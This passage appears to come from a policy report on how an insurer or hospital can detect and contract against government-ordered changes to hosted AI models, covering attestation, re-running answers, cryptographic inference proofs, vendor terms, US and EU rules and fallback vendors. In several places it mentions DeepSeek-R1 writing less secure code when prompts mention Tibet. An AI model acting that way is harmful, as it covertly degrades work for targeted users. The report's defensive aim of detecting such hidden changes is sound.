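The insurer can't re-run the model itself, because it doesn't have a closed model's weights or the vendor's hidden instructions. An independent auditor could hold both. The auditor would have to keep its own copy of the approved version. If it accepted each new set of weights from the vendor, its re-runs would reproduce any changes in them and so fail to detect them.

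An auditor who re-runs only a sample of answers can still miss rare changes. Suppose a vendor altered one answer in 10,000, and the auditor re-ran 1% of a million answers. The auditor would have about a 63% chance of re-running at least one of the hundred altered answers. It could then compare the original with the re-run, which is much easier than deciding whether a single letter looks suspicious.

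### Cryptographic proof of the computation

A cryptographic proof is a file showing that particular weights, which the vendor committed to in advance, produced a particular answer, without the need for an auditor or special hardware. The vendor writes out the calculation as a table of numbers and equations and commits to the table with a hash. It then shows that the equations hold in random combinations it could not have predicted. If the vendor altered even one step, the proof would almost certainly fail.

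The cost of proving which model ran has fallen quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models. By November, Solberg could prove a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (*Sable*, 2026). The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents at public prices. At that price, an insurer that handled 100,000 letters a year could have every one proved for about $6,400.

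Sable has drawbacks that its price doesn't reflect. Rounding differences would break a proof, so the vendor has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's most likely next token matched the original's in 86.3% of cases, and its score on a broad knowledge test was 81.8%, down from 83.2%. Adopting Sable would therefore change the model, and the insurer would need a new baseline. Each proof is also about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal enough to expose a closed model, so Solberg recommends the system only for open-weight models.

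Anthropic's FlashProve, described in Solberg's comparison, makes proofs while keeping the model's weights secret. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and by default covers only one token, the most likely one after a passage of 1,024 tokens. The system does not check the random choices that most services use to pick tokens. According to Song, making a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server takes to read the prompt.

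Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, is separate from Anthropic's and works differently. It leaves the vendor's normal service unchanged and checks a random sample of the calculation afterwards. The vendor commits to its hidden instructions as well as its weights, but a classifier that runs as a separate model needs its own commitment. So far the full proof has worked on a model with 0.6 billion weights, where it took 450 seconds.

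The default settings of FlashProve-Next let a vendor get just under half of the calculation wrong without detection. Song chose these settings to catch vendors that save money by substituting a cheaper model, which would change nearly all of the calculation. The system explicitly does not aim to detect small changes to the wording of an answer. A government that wanted one paragraph softened would not be trying to save computing power, so the system could miss the change that worries the insurer.

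Proofs are also beginning to cover AI agents, which call a model many times to complete a task. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a run of a real coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds.

| Method | What the customer has to trust | Can it keep weights secret from the customer? | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | The chip maker, its keys and the security of the chip | Yes | Protected hardware; one hash of the weights at startup |
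| Re-running answers | An auditor that holds the weights | Yes | A second run of each sampled answer |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the checking software | With some systems | 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model for Solberg's system |

Attestation is the most realistic choice for a large commercial service today. Proofs make sense for a small number of important decisions or for smaller open models. They may become practical for much wider use if costs keep falling at the present rate.

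### What a government could still order

All three methods show that a model is the same as before, not that it behaves well. DeepSeek-R1 could pass every check while writing insecure code for Tibetan clients. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 was present at release, so the first report would have reflected the model with the safeguard in place, and later reports would have matched it. Attestation would likewise not reveal a change that a state imposed before customers recorded a baseline.

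A government could also force the chip maker to vouch for a false processor. Customers trust a report because the chip maker vouches for the processor that signed it, so the vendor could then produce any report it liked. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies, so attestation would protect a European insurer less well against the US government than against its own. Flaws in the chip's firmware or leaked keys could also let the vendor forge reports, even without a government order. A cryptographic proof avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on a secret key in the hardware.

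Even so, attestation would make a secret order harder to carry out. A British vendor that received a notice might have to keep it secret, but it could not make an uncompromised processor sign the old hash for a new model. It would have to publish a new hash, stop sending reports, or get the chip maker to cooperate. The insurer would see the new hash or the missing report, but wouldn't know the reason.

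The vendor could best hide an ordered change among its routine updates. A new hash that arrived with a dozen others, under a changelog entry about "reliability improvements", would not look like the result of a government order. The insurer can't investigate every update, but it can avoid using new versions on live claims until they pass its tests, provided the vendor keeps the old version running in the meantime.

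## What a contract can and cannot secure

A vendor doesn't have to keep an old version running while customers test the new one unless a contract requires it. Most customers accept the vendor's standard terms, which give them little protection against a change ordered by a government. A large customer can sometimes negotiate better terms. These can set what the vendor tells the customer, how long the customer has to react and who bears the cost, but they can't make the vendor disobey a lawful order.

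### The vendors' standard terms

In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI reserves the right to update its services "periodically". If an update "materially reduces" their functionality, OpenAI emails the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. The email doesn't have to arrive before the update. An update that slanted some answers might not count as a reduction in functionality, in which case OpenAI wouldn't have to email the customer.

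OpenAI's terms let it "limit or suspend" access if "it is required to do so by law". It promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but it can act without warning where reasonably necessary. Anthropic's terms let it suspend access if supplying the customer is "prohibited by applicable law" or would materially increase its costs, and it accepts "no liability" for the consequences. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded this wording in *Unilateral Suspension Right* in May 2026, a month before the Fable 5 shutdown. It counts similar clauses at 263 of the 352 platforms it follows.

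Both provisions are about access, and neither covers a vendor that keeps the service running but alters the model because a government insisted. Under OpenAI's agreement, that change would be an ordinary update.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinned versions | The clause on updates makes no exception for them | Documentation promises fixed weights and configuration, but not fixed classifiers or routing |
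| Notice of a change | An email if functionality falls materially | A new model name for new weights |
| When the law intervenes | May limit or suspend access | May suspend access |
| Remedy | A right to leave on 30 days' notice; damages usually capped at a year's fees | No liability for a suspension |

Anthropic also promises to email customers when it updates its commercial terms, but that promise doesn't cover changes to its models. Vendors differ widely in how much notice they give before retiring a model, and Facchini's two cases suggest that customers can't rely on getting the full notice period.

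OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation described a version as fixed, a customer could claim that changing it broke the warranty. But the agreement excludes lost profits and caps most damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At the prices used for the insurer's monthly test, 100,000 claim letters a year would cost about $800. The insurer could therefore recover about $800 for a change that might have affected thousands of claims.

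Leaving can also be expensive. If a customer has committed to a minimum spend, the unpaid part falls due when the agreement ends, unless the customer terminated "for cause". The termination clause doesn't specify whether a loss of functionality counts as cause.

### Why a contract cannot override an order

Courts will not enforce a promise to break the law. If a government issues an order after the contract is signed, the law also tends to excuse the vendor from any obligation the order makes impracticable. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, applies this excuse to both foreign and domestic orders.

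The parties can still agree on who bears the financial loss if the model changes. The vendor can promise that the customer may leave and get its money back, whatever the reason for the change. The vendor can keep that promise without disobeying anyone, whereas a promise never to alter the model, even under a court order, would be worthless.

Some laws may interfere even with that, such as the liability protections in the Defense Production Act and in Britain's rules on national security notices. A refund is more likely to survive these provisions than a claim for damages, since it returns money for a service the customer did not get and doesn't treat the vendor as a wrongdoer, but this argument is untested.

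### What the US government asks for

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for much of the US government, has more bargaining power than almost any other customer. It published a draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, three days after the date on the Pentagon's formal designations of Anthropic. Under the draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies. The draft would also have licensed the government to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", much like what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic.

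GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would therefore have had to comply through the outer layers, by switching off a classifier or rewriting hidden instructions. It could have kept any refusals trained into the model.

Contractors objected, and GSA published a much-revised draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, agrees. But *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists the ban among the provisions that stayed. It is more likely that the ban was dropped, because it was part of the March licence, which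 all three accounts agree GSA had narrowed.

In June GSA also asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign-owned models, where changes "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions without changing the contracting entity" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Contractors must now disclose whether a model was modified at a foreign government's request or to meet foreign requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause is a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can apply immediately and can rescind. Formal rulemaking is to follow. Neither article mentions a ban on refusals. Wiley's *GSA Releases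 Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives 6 November as the planned date for adding the clause to GSA's main schedule of supplier contracts.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing a model | Reasonable effort to provide an overlap of 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones | 30 days' notice and an overlap | 30 days' notice, or five business days after the developer announces a retirement |
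| A change that weakens safeguards or truthfulness | Notice within seven days of identifying it | The same | The same |
| Changes made for foreign governments | Disclosure within 30 days of award | The same | Disclosure after due diligence |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Cost of removing a model after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set in each contract | Up to 25% of the order |

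The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the government may learn of it only after using the altered model.

A private customer that copied the clause would also need to widen it. GSA asks only about changes made for foreign governments, because it doesn't need to ask about its own. A European insurer would want to know about changes made for any government, including the US government.

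Many federal contractors don't control the models they supply. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that developers "typically do not share" whether they have configured a model to comply with foreign law. It asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when a developer refuses to cooperate. The final clause requires contractors to use "best efforts" in vetting their AI subcontractors, so the government may still not find out if a developer refuses to say.

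### What EU law adds

An insurer in the European Union can point to legal requirements when it negotiates. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, specifies what banks, insurers and other financial firms must include in their contracts with technology suppliers. Every contract must cover, among other things, where the supplier provides the service, how the customer gets its data back and when the customer can terminate.

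The requirements are stricter if the service supports a critical or important function, which an insurer's claims handling probably is. The firm must then have the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the service, and must keep providing it for a transition period if the firm leaves. The firm must also be able to end the contract if its monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter how the service performs, including material changes.

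That last right would be useful after a government forced a vendor to change its model. But DORA is mainly about outages, cyberattacks and failing suppliers, and a model can meet every target for speed and availability while giving some slanted answers. DORA also does not require a vendor to reveal a secret order from another country's government.

The EU also has model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, last revised in March 2025. They are optional, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They cover documentation, logs, human oversight, explanations and audits, and leave payment and liability to the main contract. A private customer could borrow the provisions on logs and audits to get the records it would need to investigate a change, but it would have to write its own provision for changes that a state demands.

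### Notice with reasons

Notice gives the customer time to test a new version before relying on it. Knowing the reason for a change also helps the customer decide what to test. If the insurer knows that a regulator wanted fewer answers about weapons, it can probably skip most of its claim letters and check those about war damage.

The vendor often adjusts its classifiers and routing. For the vendor, the main drawback of giving 30 days' notice of every adjustment is that it would delay urgent fixes. It would also swamp customers with emails. A sensible compromise is advance notice of changes that could affect answers, plus a public log of all other changes.

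A gag order can prohibit the vendor from saying why it changed a model, so the contract should separate the duty to give notice from any duty to explain. If the vendor must announce *every* change of a certain kind, announcing one doesn't reveal that a government required it.

### A warranty about government orders

In a warranty, the vendor would state that it has not changed the model at a state's demand without disclosing the change. To sign this honestly, the vendor's lawyers would have to ask its engineers why they made each change, and few companies record those reasons systematically. It is also hard to define which changes count. A vendor that sells worldwide adds filters with many countries' laws in mind, and a warranty that listed them all would give the insurer little useful information. A better warranty would cover changes to models already in use and include demands made without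 a formal order, as GSA does by covering foreign governments' requests.

A vendor under a gag order cannot truthfully renew such a warranty, and its refusal would suggest that it had received an order. Some companies deliberately create this kind of signal with a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that the company has received no secret order, which it stops publishing if it receives one. Apple's first transparency report, in 2013, stated that the company had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, a US surveillance power. Later reports left the statement out, and observers disagreed about whether Apple had received an order or had just changed its reporting.

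In the United States, canaries rely on the theory that the government may be able to forbid a company to speak but would have more trouble forcing it to publish a lie. That theory is largely untested, and it is weaker in Britain, where a company may not disclose even that a notice exists. The Home Office could argue that a company discloses the notice if it deliberately stops publishing its canary. Legislators can also ban canaries directly. Under a 2015 Australian law, it is an offence to disclose either that certain warrants for journalists' data exist or that they do not.

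A canary costs almost nothing, but customers should not count on it working under a gag order. Even a successful canary works only once, and it doesn't show which model or customer is affected or what changed.

### A duty to contest orders

The vendor is usually the only party that can challenge an order, because the customer may not know about it. Some data-transfer contracts already include a duty to challenge government demands. Since 2021, the EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad have required the recipient to check whether a government's demand for the data is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds to think it unlawful, and try to lift any ban on disclosing it. A vendor could accept the same duties for demands to change a model.

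A vendor's promise to challenge a government demand would be more useful against a British notice, which the vendor need not obey during a review, than against a Defense Production Act order. The vendor would have to pay legal fees and might lose the government's goodwill, so it would expect customers to pay for some of that risk.

A vendor's duty to challenge the government is difficult to enforce. Anthropic negotiated over Fable 5 and got the export control lifted in 18 days, so a contract that forced it to sue might have left its customers worse off. But if the vendor can choose between suing and negotiating, it can call almost any conversation with officials a challenge. And if officials apply only informal pressure, there may be nothing for a court to review.

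### The right to test

GSA has reserved the right to run automated tests on the model its staff use. Under the March draft, it could run them at any time and keep the questions secret. Secrecy helps because a vendor can't tune a model to pass questions the vendor has never seen.

This is the easiest protection for a private customer to negotiate, because the insurer's tests cost a few dollars each and it pays for them itself. The insurer still needs explicit permission, because OpenAI's agreement prohibits reverse engineering and extracting data in unauthorised ways, and hourly one-token prompts might look like either. The insurer should also make sure it can show the results to an auditor or regulator.

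Even with a contractual right to test the model, the insurer may miss a change that affects only rare requests. If it does find a change, it may have no remedy unless the contract specifies a consequence.

### A frozen version for a set period

With a freeze, the vendor keeps the whole served model, including its classifiers and hidden instructions, unchanged for an agreed time. The customer's test results remain valid during that time. The vendor has to reserve hardware for an old model that fewer and fewer customers use, so it will want a higher price or a minimum spend.

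The vendor will also want an exception for urgent security fixes, which is reasonable, since a frozen Fable 5 would have kept the gap that Amazon's researchers found. But the July classifier was a security fix, so the exception would have let Anthropic add it during the freeze. The customer can limit the exception by requiring the vendor to announce each fix and keep it as narrow as the problem allows.

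Even GSA didn't get a real freeze. If a third-party developer retires one of its models, the contractor need only make "best efforts" to give the government access to the model's successor, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). A freeze also doesn't help if the government considers the old version dangerous, because it will want that version removed.

### Exit and refund

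A right to leave applies whatever the cause of the change, so the customer never has to prove that a government was involved. The contract should cancel any remaining minimum spend and return prepaid fees. Five business days is too short to decide, because the insurer would need to rerun its letters, read the changed answers and test a replacement. Two months would be more realistic.

The vendor has less certain revenue when customers can leave freely, so it may offer them smaller discounts. It will also object to paying for the customer's move. GSA makes the contractor liable for some removal costs, but only after a termination for cause.

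A refund doesn't give the insurer another model. To switch to one, the insurer needs its prompts, stored answers and test results in a form other systems can read. If it paid the vendor to train the model further on the insurer's letters, it may have to repeat that training elsewhere, because vendors of closed models rarely hand over the weights.

### The same duties on resellers

If the insurer buys through a cloud company or an application maker, its contract is with that company, and the developer has promised the insurer nothing. The reseller must therefore get each promise from its own supplier and pass it down the chain, an arrangement lawyers call a flow-down. Small resellers may be unable to get such terms from a large developer, and those that can will charge for the extra work.

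GSA's June draft assigned separate duties to four roles in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the company that delivers the finished product. The final clause requires contractors to pass requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop.

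That principle makes sense for privacy but leaves a gap for compelled modifications. A developer can train an altered model and hand the weights to a cloud company without ever seeing a customer's data. The flow-down would then not bind the developer, the company best placed to make the change. Customers should attach the duties to anyone who can alter the served model.

GSA also lets contractors omit its foreign-control requirements for "fully open" models, whose developers publish their training data, code and weights. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the same exemption for open-source components. Models whose developers publish only the weights do not qualify. The distinction is sensible because anyone could download DeepSeek-R1's weights and still not know why political words made its code less secure.

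### A sample clause

The insurer could propose something like this:

1. The vendor will give the model a new version name whenever it changes the weights, instructions, classifiers, routing or settings in a way that could affect the customer's answers. It will announce the change 30 days in advance, or as early as the law and any emergency allow.
2. The announcement will describe the change and, unless the law forbids it, say whether a public authority asked for it.
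3. The vendor will keep the old version available for 90 days after the announcement, unless a binding written order prevents this.
4. The customer may test the model at any time. If a test that both sides have agreed on shows a change, the model counts as changed, whatever the cause.
5. If the model changes or becomes unavailable, the customer may leave within 60 days. It will owe nothing for the remaining term and will get back any prepaid fees for that term.
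6. The vendor will require the same of every company it relies on that can alter the model.

In the Fable 5 shutdown, the insurer could at best have had a few hours' notice. It could leave the contract and recover its prepaid fees. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have broken paragraph 3, because the order did not cover US citizens. An insurer whose staff were all US citizens could argue that the order did not prevent Anthropic from serving it. A careful vendor would ask for an exception in the contract for cases where it cannot separate the customers it may serve from the rest. The insurer could accept that exception if it kept its refund, because winning the argument would not have restored the service that evening.

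**An announced new filter.** Suppose the vendor adds a filtering classifier to a model already in use, after officials have threatened to restrict the model but have issued no order about its behaviour. The insurer would get a new version name, a description of the filter and, if the vendor complied honestly with paragraph 2, notice that officials had asked for it. The insurer could run its letters through the new version and count the extra refusals while the old version was still available.

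The vendor might refuse to keep the old version because officials would object. Under the sample wording, that would be a breach, since a threat is not a binding written order. Vendors will push to replace "binding written order" with "government request". The insurer should resist this change, because officials could then release the vendor from its promise with a phone call. The insurer could instead offer to accept the exit and refund in paragraph 5 as its only remedy for such a breach. The vendor could then give in to the pressure, but it would have to let dissatisfied customers leave.

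If a secret order forbids the vendor from explaining a change but not from announcing it, the insurer still gets a new version name, which is enough to prompt a test. If the order also forbids announcing the change, the vendor will break paragraph 1 and the insurer won't know that it has a claim.

Paragraph 4 is meant for this situation. The insurer can show the vendor its test result and leave, and the vendor can accept the result without confirming or denying that an order exists. The vendor will insist on a lower false-alarm rate than the insurer's monthly test has, because each false alarm would let the insurer leave when nothing had changed. To meet that rate, the insurer would need more letters in each sample. Paragraph 4 would still not help if the agreed test missed a conditional change.

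## Using several vendors, domestic hosting or one's own copy

The right to leave a contract is only useful to the insurer if it has another model to move to. It could line up a second vendor, pay for a model hosted in its own country, or keep a copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. These remedies protect against different things:

- *Independence from one vendor* means that work can continue if one company's model changes or disappears.
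- *Independence from one state* means that no single government can change or stop every model the customer uses.
- *Independence from later changes* means that the model stays as it was when the customer tested it.

| Arrangement | From one vendor | From one state | From later changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second vendor in the same country | Yes | No | No |
| Second vendor in another country | Yes | Yes, unless both governments act | No |
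| Foreign vendor's model on domestic machines | No | No | No |
| Domestic vendor with its own model and machines | No | From foreign states only | No |
| Open-weight copy on rented machines | From the developer, but not from the host | Depends on the host | Mostly |
| Open-weight copy on the customer's machines | Yes | From foreign states | Yes |

### A second vendor

In the US government's two big disputes with Anthropic in 2026, a second American vendor would have been enough, because officials acted against only one company. But Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum covered every vendor selling AI services to the Pentagon, and the task force's October demand covered AI companies generally. In late June, while Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was also limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Customers still had both companies' older models, but most could not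 get the newest from either.

Suppose each of two vendors has a 10% chance of having to change its model in a given year. If the risks are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that both models change. If both vendors are subject to a government that always acts against the whole industry, that chance is 10%, and the second vendor provides no extra protection. Splitting work between two vendors also gives the customer more model changes to watch for. If the risks are unrelated, there is a 19% chance that at least one model changes.

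A substitute only helps once the customer knows it needs one. Software can switch over automatically after a shutdown, but after a quiet change the insurer would keep sending letters to the altered model until a test detected the change. The insurer could send a few dozen letters a week to both its usual model and the substitute. A sudden rise in disagreement between them would suggest that one had changed.

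*Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester's response to the June shutdown, recommends that companies list every process hard-coded to use one model and adopt software that can redirect work between vendors. It also recommends asking software suppliers which models they use and whether they have tested substitutes.

### The work of testing a replacement

Models behave differently, so a switch can require new engineering and design work, as Forrester notes, even though changing the model's name in the software takes minutes. The insurer can't use its old baseline to approve a replacement, because two models will word almost every letter differently. Somebody has to judge whether the new drafts are good enough.

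Running the insurer's 1,140 test letters costs about $9, but reading the drafts at three minutes each would take 57 hours. The insurer would then adjust its instructions and read another sample. It would also have to redesign the human checks it built around the first model's mistakes. Much of this work has to be repeated whenever the second vendor issues a new version, so a substitute that nobody has tested for a year offers little protection.

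### Whether to buy outside the United States

The case for leaving American vendors starts with how the US government treated one of them. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the February designation had made American AI riskier for defence contractors relative to Chinese open-weight models. Those models had many of the same abilities and cost much less, and Washington had not designated any Chinese AI company a supply-chain risk. Duffy meant this as a warning to Washington, not as advice to buy Chinese models. European customers have a stronger reason to switch, because the June directive was aimed at foreigners.

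Forrester calls the instinct to switch vendors "understandable and wrong" because replacing dependence on one vendor with dependence on another "simply relocates risk". A European or Chinese vendor is subject to its own government and export rules, and for American companies a Chinese vendor brings a more direct risk of state access.

Some customers would still be better off if the risk came from a different government. A European hospital is probably safer from a shutdown if its vendor answers to a government that also has to keep the hospital running. The hospital can also challenge that government in courts it knows. But its own government is more likely than a distant one to care what a model tells local people about local politics.

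The reply is also weaker if the customer adds a foreign vendor rather than switching to one, because two governments would then have to act before the customer lost both models. Forrester itself recommends considering vendors in other regions as back-ups.

A supplier's nationality doesn't always show who trained its model or who runs the machines, so a customer has to ask about both. Lovable, a Stockholm company whose product builds websites and apps from a conversation, sends its users' prompts to models made by Anthropic and Google, according to *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026). The German translation company DeepL trains its own models and used to process customers' text only on its own servers. *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) reports that DeepL told paying customers in April 2026 that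 it would also start using Amazon's cloud, and attributes the move partly to multinational customers, who want the same fast service everywhere.

### Domestic hosting

Running a model on machines in the customer's own country can satisfy local rules on data. It does little to protect the customer if a government forces the vendor to make a change, because the vendor still controls the model. It also would not have kept Fable 5 available in June. Anthropic could not have continued serving a Frankfurt hospital by running the model in Frankfurt.

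The customer may also get an older model. In August, tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that OpenAI's customers in the United Arab Emirates could have their prompts processed on chips inside the country, but only if they used GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* gave the same limit for both ChatGPT and the API at the end of August. GPT-5.2 was then more than eight months old, and OpenAI had widely released GPT-5.6 in July.

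The limit no longer applies. By late October, OpenAI had added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to ChatGPT in the UAE, and a month later the option covered the GPT-5.6 family. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, API customers there could use GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.2. The newer GPT-6.1 models supported only the US and European regions. UAE customers therefore still get new models late, though the delay has shrunk. They also need extra approval and, as in other regions, pay 10% more for recent models through the API.

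In seven of OpenAI's ten API regions, including Britain and Japan, a customer can store data locally, but OpenAI may process it elsewhere. Even where the model runs locally, OpenAI may route requests outside the region, and a government could order a change to the router.

Local hosting can also expose a model to pressure from a second government, because a vendor with expensive data centres in a country has more to lose by refusing that country's demands. This is a concern in the UAE, which reportedly hoped for a ChatGPT that followed the monarchy's political line.

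### Keeping an open-weight copy

If a customer downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer can't alter that copy remotely, no matter who orders it to. The customer's own government could still order the customer to change the model, but then the customer would know.

Many customers would rent the machines. Oracle, for example, has offered OpenAI's open-weight models on dedicated chips in the UAE since June (*OpenAI gpt-oss Models Available on B200 Dedicated AI Clusters in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Oracle is an American company, so the US government could order it to stop or tamper with the service. But a customer that kept its own copy of the weights and settings could move to another host and keep nearly the same model. It would need a short check for differences in the serving software instead of a full test of an unfamiliar model.

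A customer's own copy of a model keeps whatever the developer trained into it. A frozen copy of DeepSeek-R1, for example, would still write less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. The customer could retrain the model, at the risk of side effects elsewhere, but nobody will send the customer a corrected version of its stored weights.

The software around the weights also needs security updates, and delaying them is becoming more dangerous. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Attackers could try the same with fixes for the programs that run a hospital's models.

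#### The capability gap

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It likened this gap in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The delay can be longer for particular skills, and Epoch AI later measured it at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found a delay of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

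Public tests may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, but only four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or the questions can end up in its training data. An insurer's own letters are like a private test, so an open model could do worse on them than its published scores suggest.

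For many jobs, the gap between open models and the leading proprietary ones won't matter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks for which businesses had been paying Anthropic. A copy that drafts good claim letters in January will still draft them in December. But a copy that starts four months behind the leading models will be sixteen months behind a year later if the customer doesn't replace it, and each replacement needs testing.

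#### Machines and staff

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per weight, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, which takes a rack of expensive chips. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 gigabytes in the same format and fits on one chip.

Staff will often cost more than the machines. Covering every hour of the week takes about five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays. An on-call rota needs less of their time but the same skills, which are in short supply. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from banks and technology companies warned about strong demand for AI skills and called for more training in running and governing language models.

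The insurer pays its vendor about $800 a year to process 100,000 claim letters. If it ran its own copy of a model instead, even one part-time engineer would cost many times what it saved. The copy would protect it against a change to the vendor's model, but at that volume a second vendor would probably be a better choice.

### What European authorities said and did in 2026

Financial supervisors were already worried about dependence on foreign cloud companies, and AI added to it. In February, Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at the Dutch central bank, warned that a government could order a technology company to halt services for certain customers. In *Europe's digital autonomy*, Maijoor (2026) told banks to rehearse for sanctions that force key suppliers to suspend service. He said using several vendors gives a bank more options but does not eliminate the dependence, and that no European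 company could yet replace one of the big foreign technology providers.

Maijoor also questioned whether the "sovereign" European cloud services sold by American companies would give a bank more control once a foreign government started making threats. He suggested that banks keep their own encryption keys. That would protect stored files, but a hosted model normally has to process unencrypted text, and the keys would not stop a vendor from altering the model.

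Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the European Central Bank (ECB) and other authorities asked banks what they would do if a cloud provider or data centre became unavailable at short notice. In June, the ECB (2026) told a member of the European Parliament that it had collected information on banks' AI strategies and uses. That month Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, called reducing Europe's outside dependencies "no longer a choice, but a necessity" (Elderson, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, 2026).

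Like DORA, these questions are mostly about losing a service, and they do little to prepare a bank for a model that quietly starts rejecting different loan applicants. Members of the Bank of England consortium described a problem closer to this one, in which errors spread gradually through many firms using the same technology and may become visible only when somebody compares the firms. A compelled change to a widely used model could spread the same way. The consortium's views are not official policy.

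The European Commission went further and proposed a law. In the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published on 3 June, it reported that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market and warned that decisions in other countries could disrupt service. Its proposal sets four levels of assurance for cloud services, and EU governments would assess which public services need which level. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains the requirements:

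- At level 1, the provider keeps its infrastructure and customer data in the EU.
- At level 2, the staff who operate the service must be there too, and a foreign-controlled provider must take measures to avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
- At level 3, the provider must be under EU ownership and control, or come from a country that the Commission has approved. One condition for approval is that the country cannot compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt service.
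- At level 4, there is no exception for approved countries, and nobody outside the EU may control how the software develops.

The level 3 condition nearly describes a compelled modification. Few governments could easily meet it. Britain's national security notices, for example, might disqualify British providers. But the levels apply to cloud services, so a European provider could probably meet level 3 while running a model that someone else trained in California or Hangzhou.

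Europe may also have few leading models of its own to run. In *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in November that the Commission was now emphasising industrial uses of AI over building its own top models, and that its cloud plans did not rule out US companies. After the June shutdown, Francesca Musiani of France's national research centre told Raconteur that most European companies were still putting performance and productivity ahead of full independence (*Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*).

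### A hospital with three uses

Clerks at a hypothetical public hospital in the Netherlands use a model to draft job adverts and meeting minutes. The hospital's doctors use one to turn patient records into discharge letters, which they check and sign. In the emergency department, a model reads the nurses' notes day and night and flags patients who may have sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours.

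One ordinary vendor is enough for the job adverts. If the model disappears, the clerks can write the adverts themselves, and testing a substitute would cost more than the interruption.

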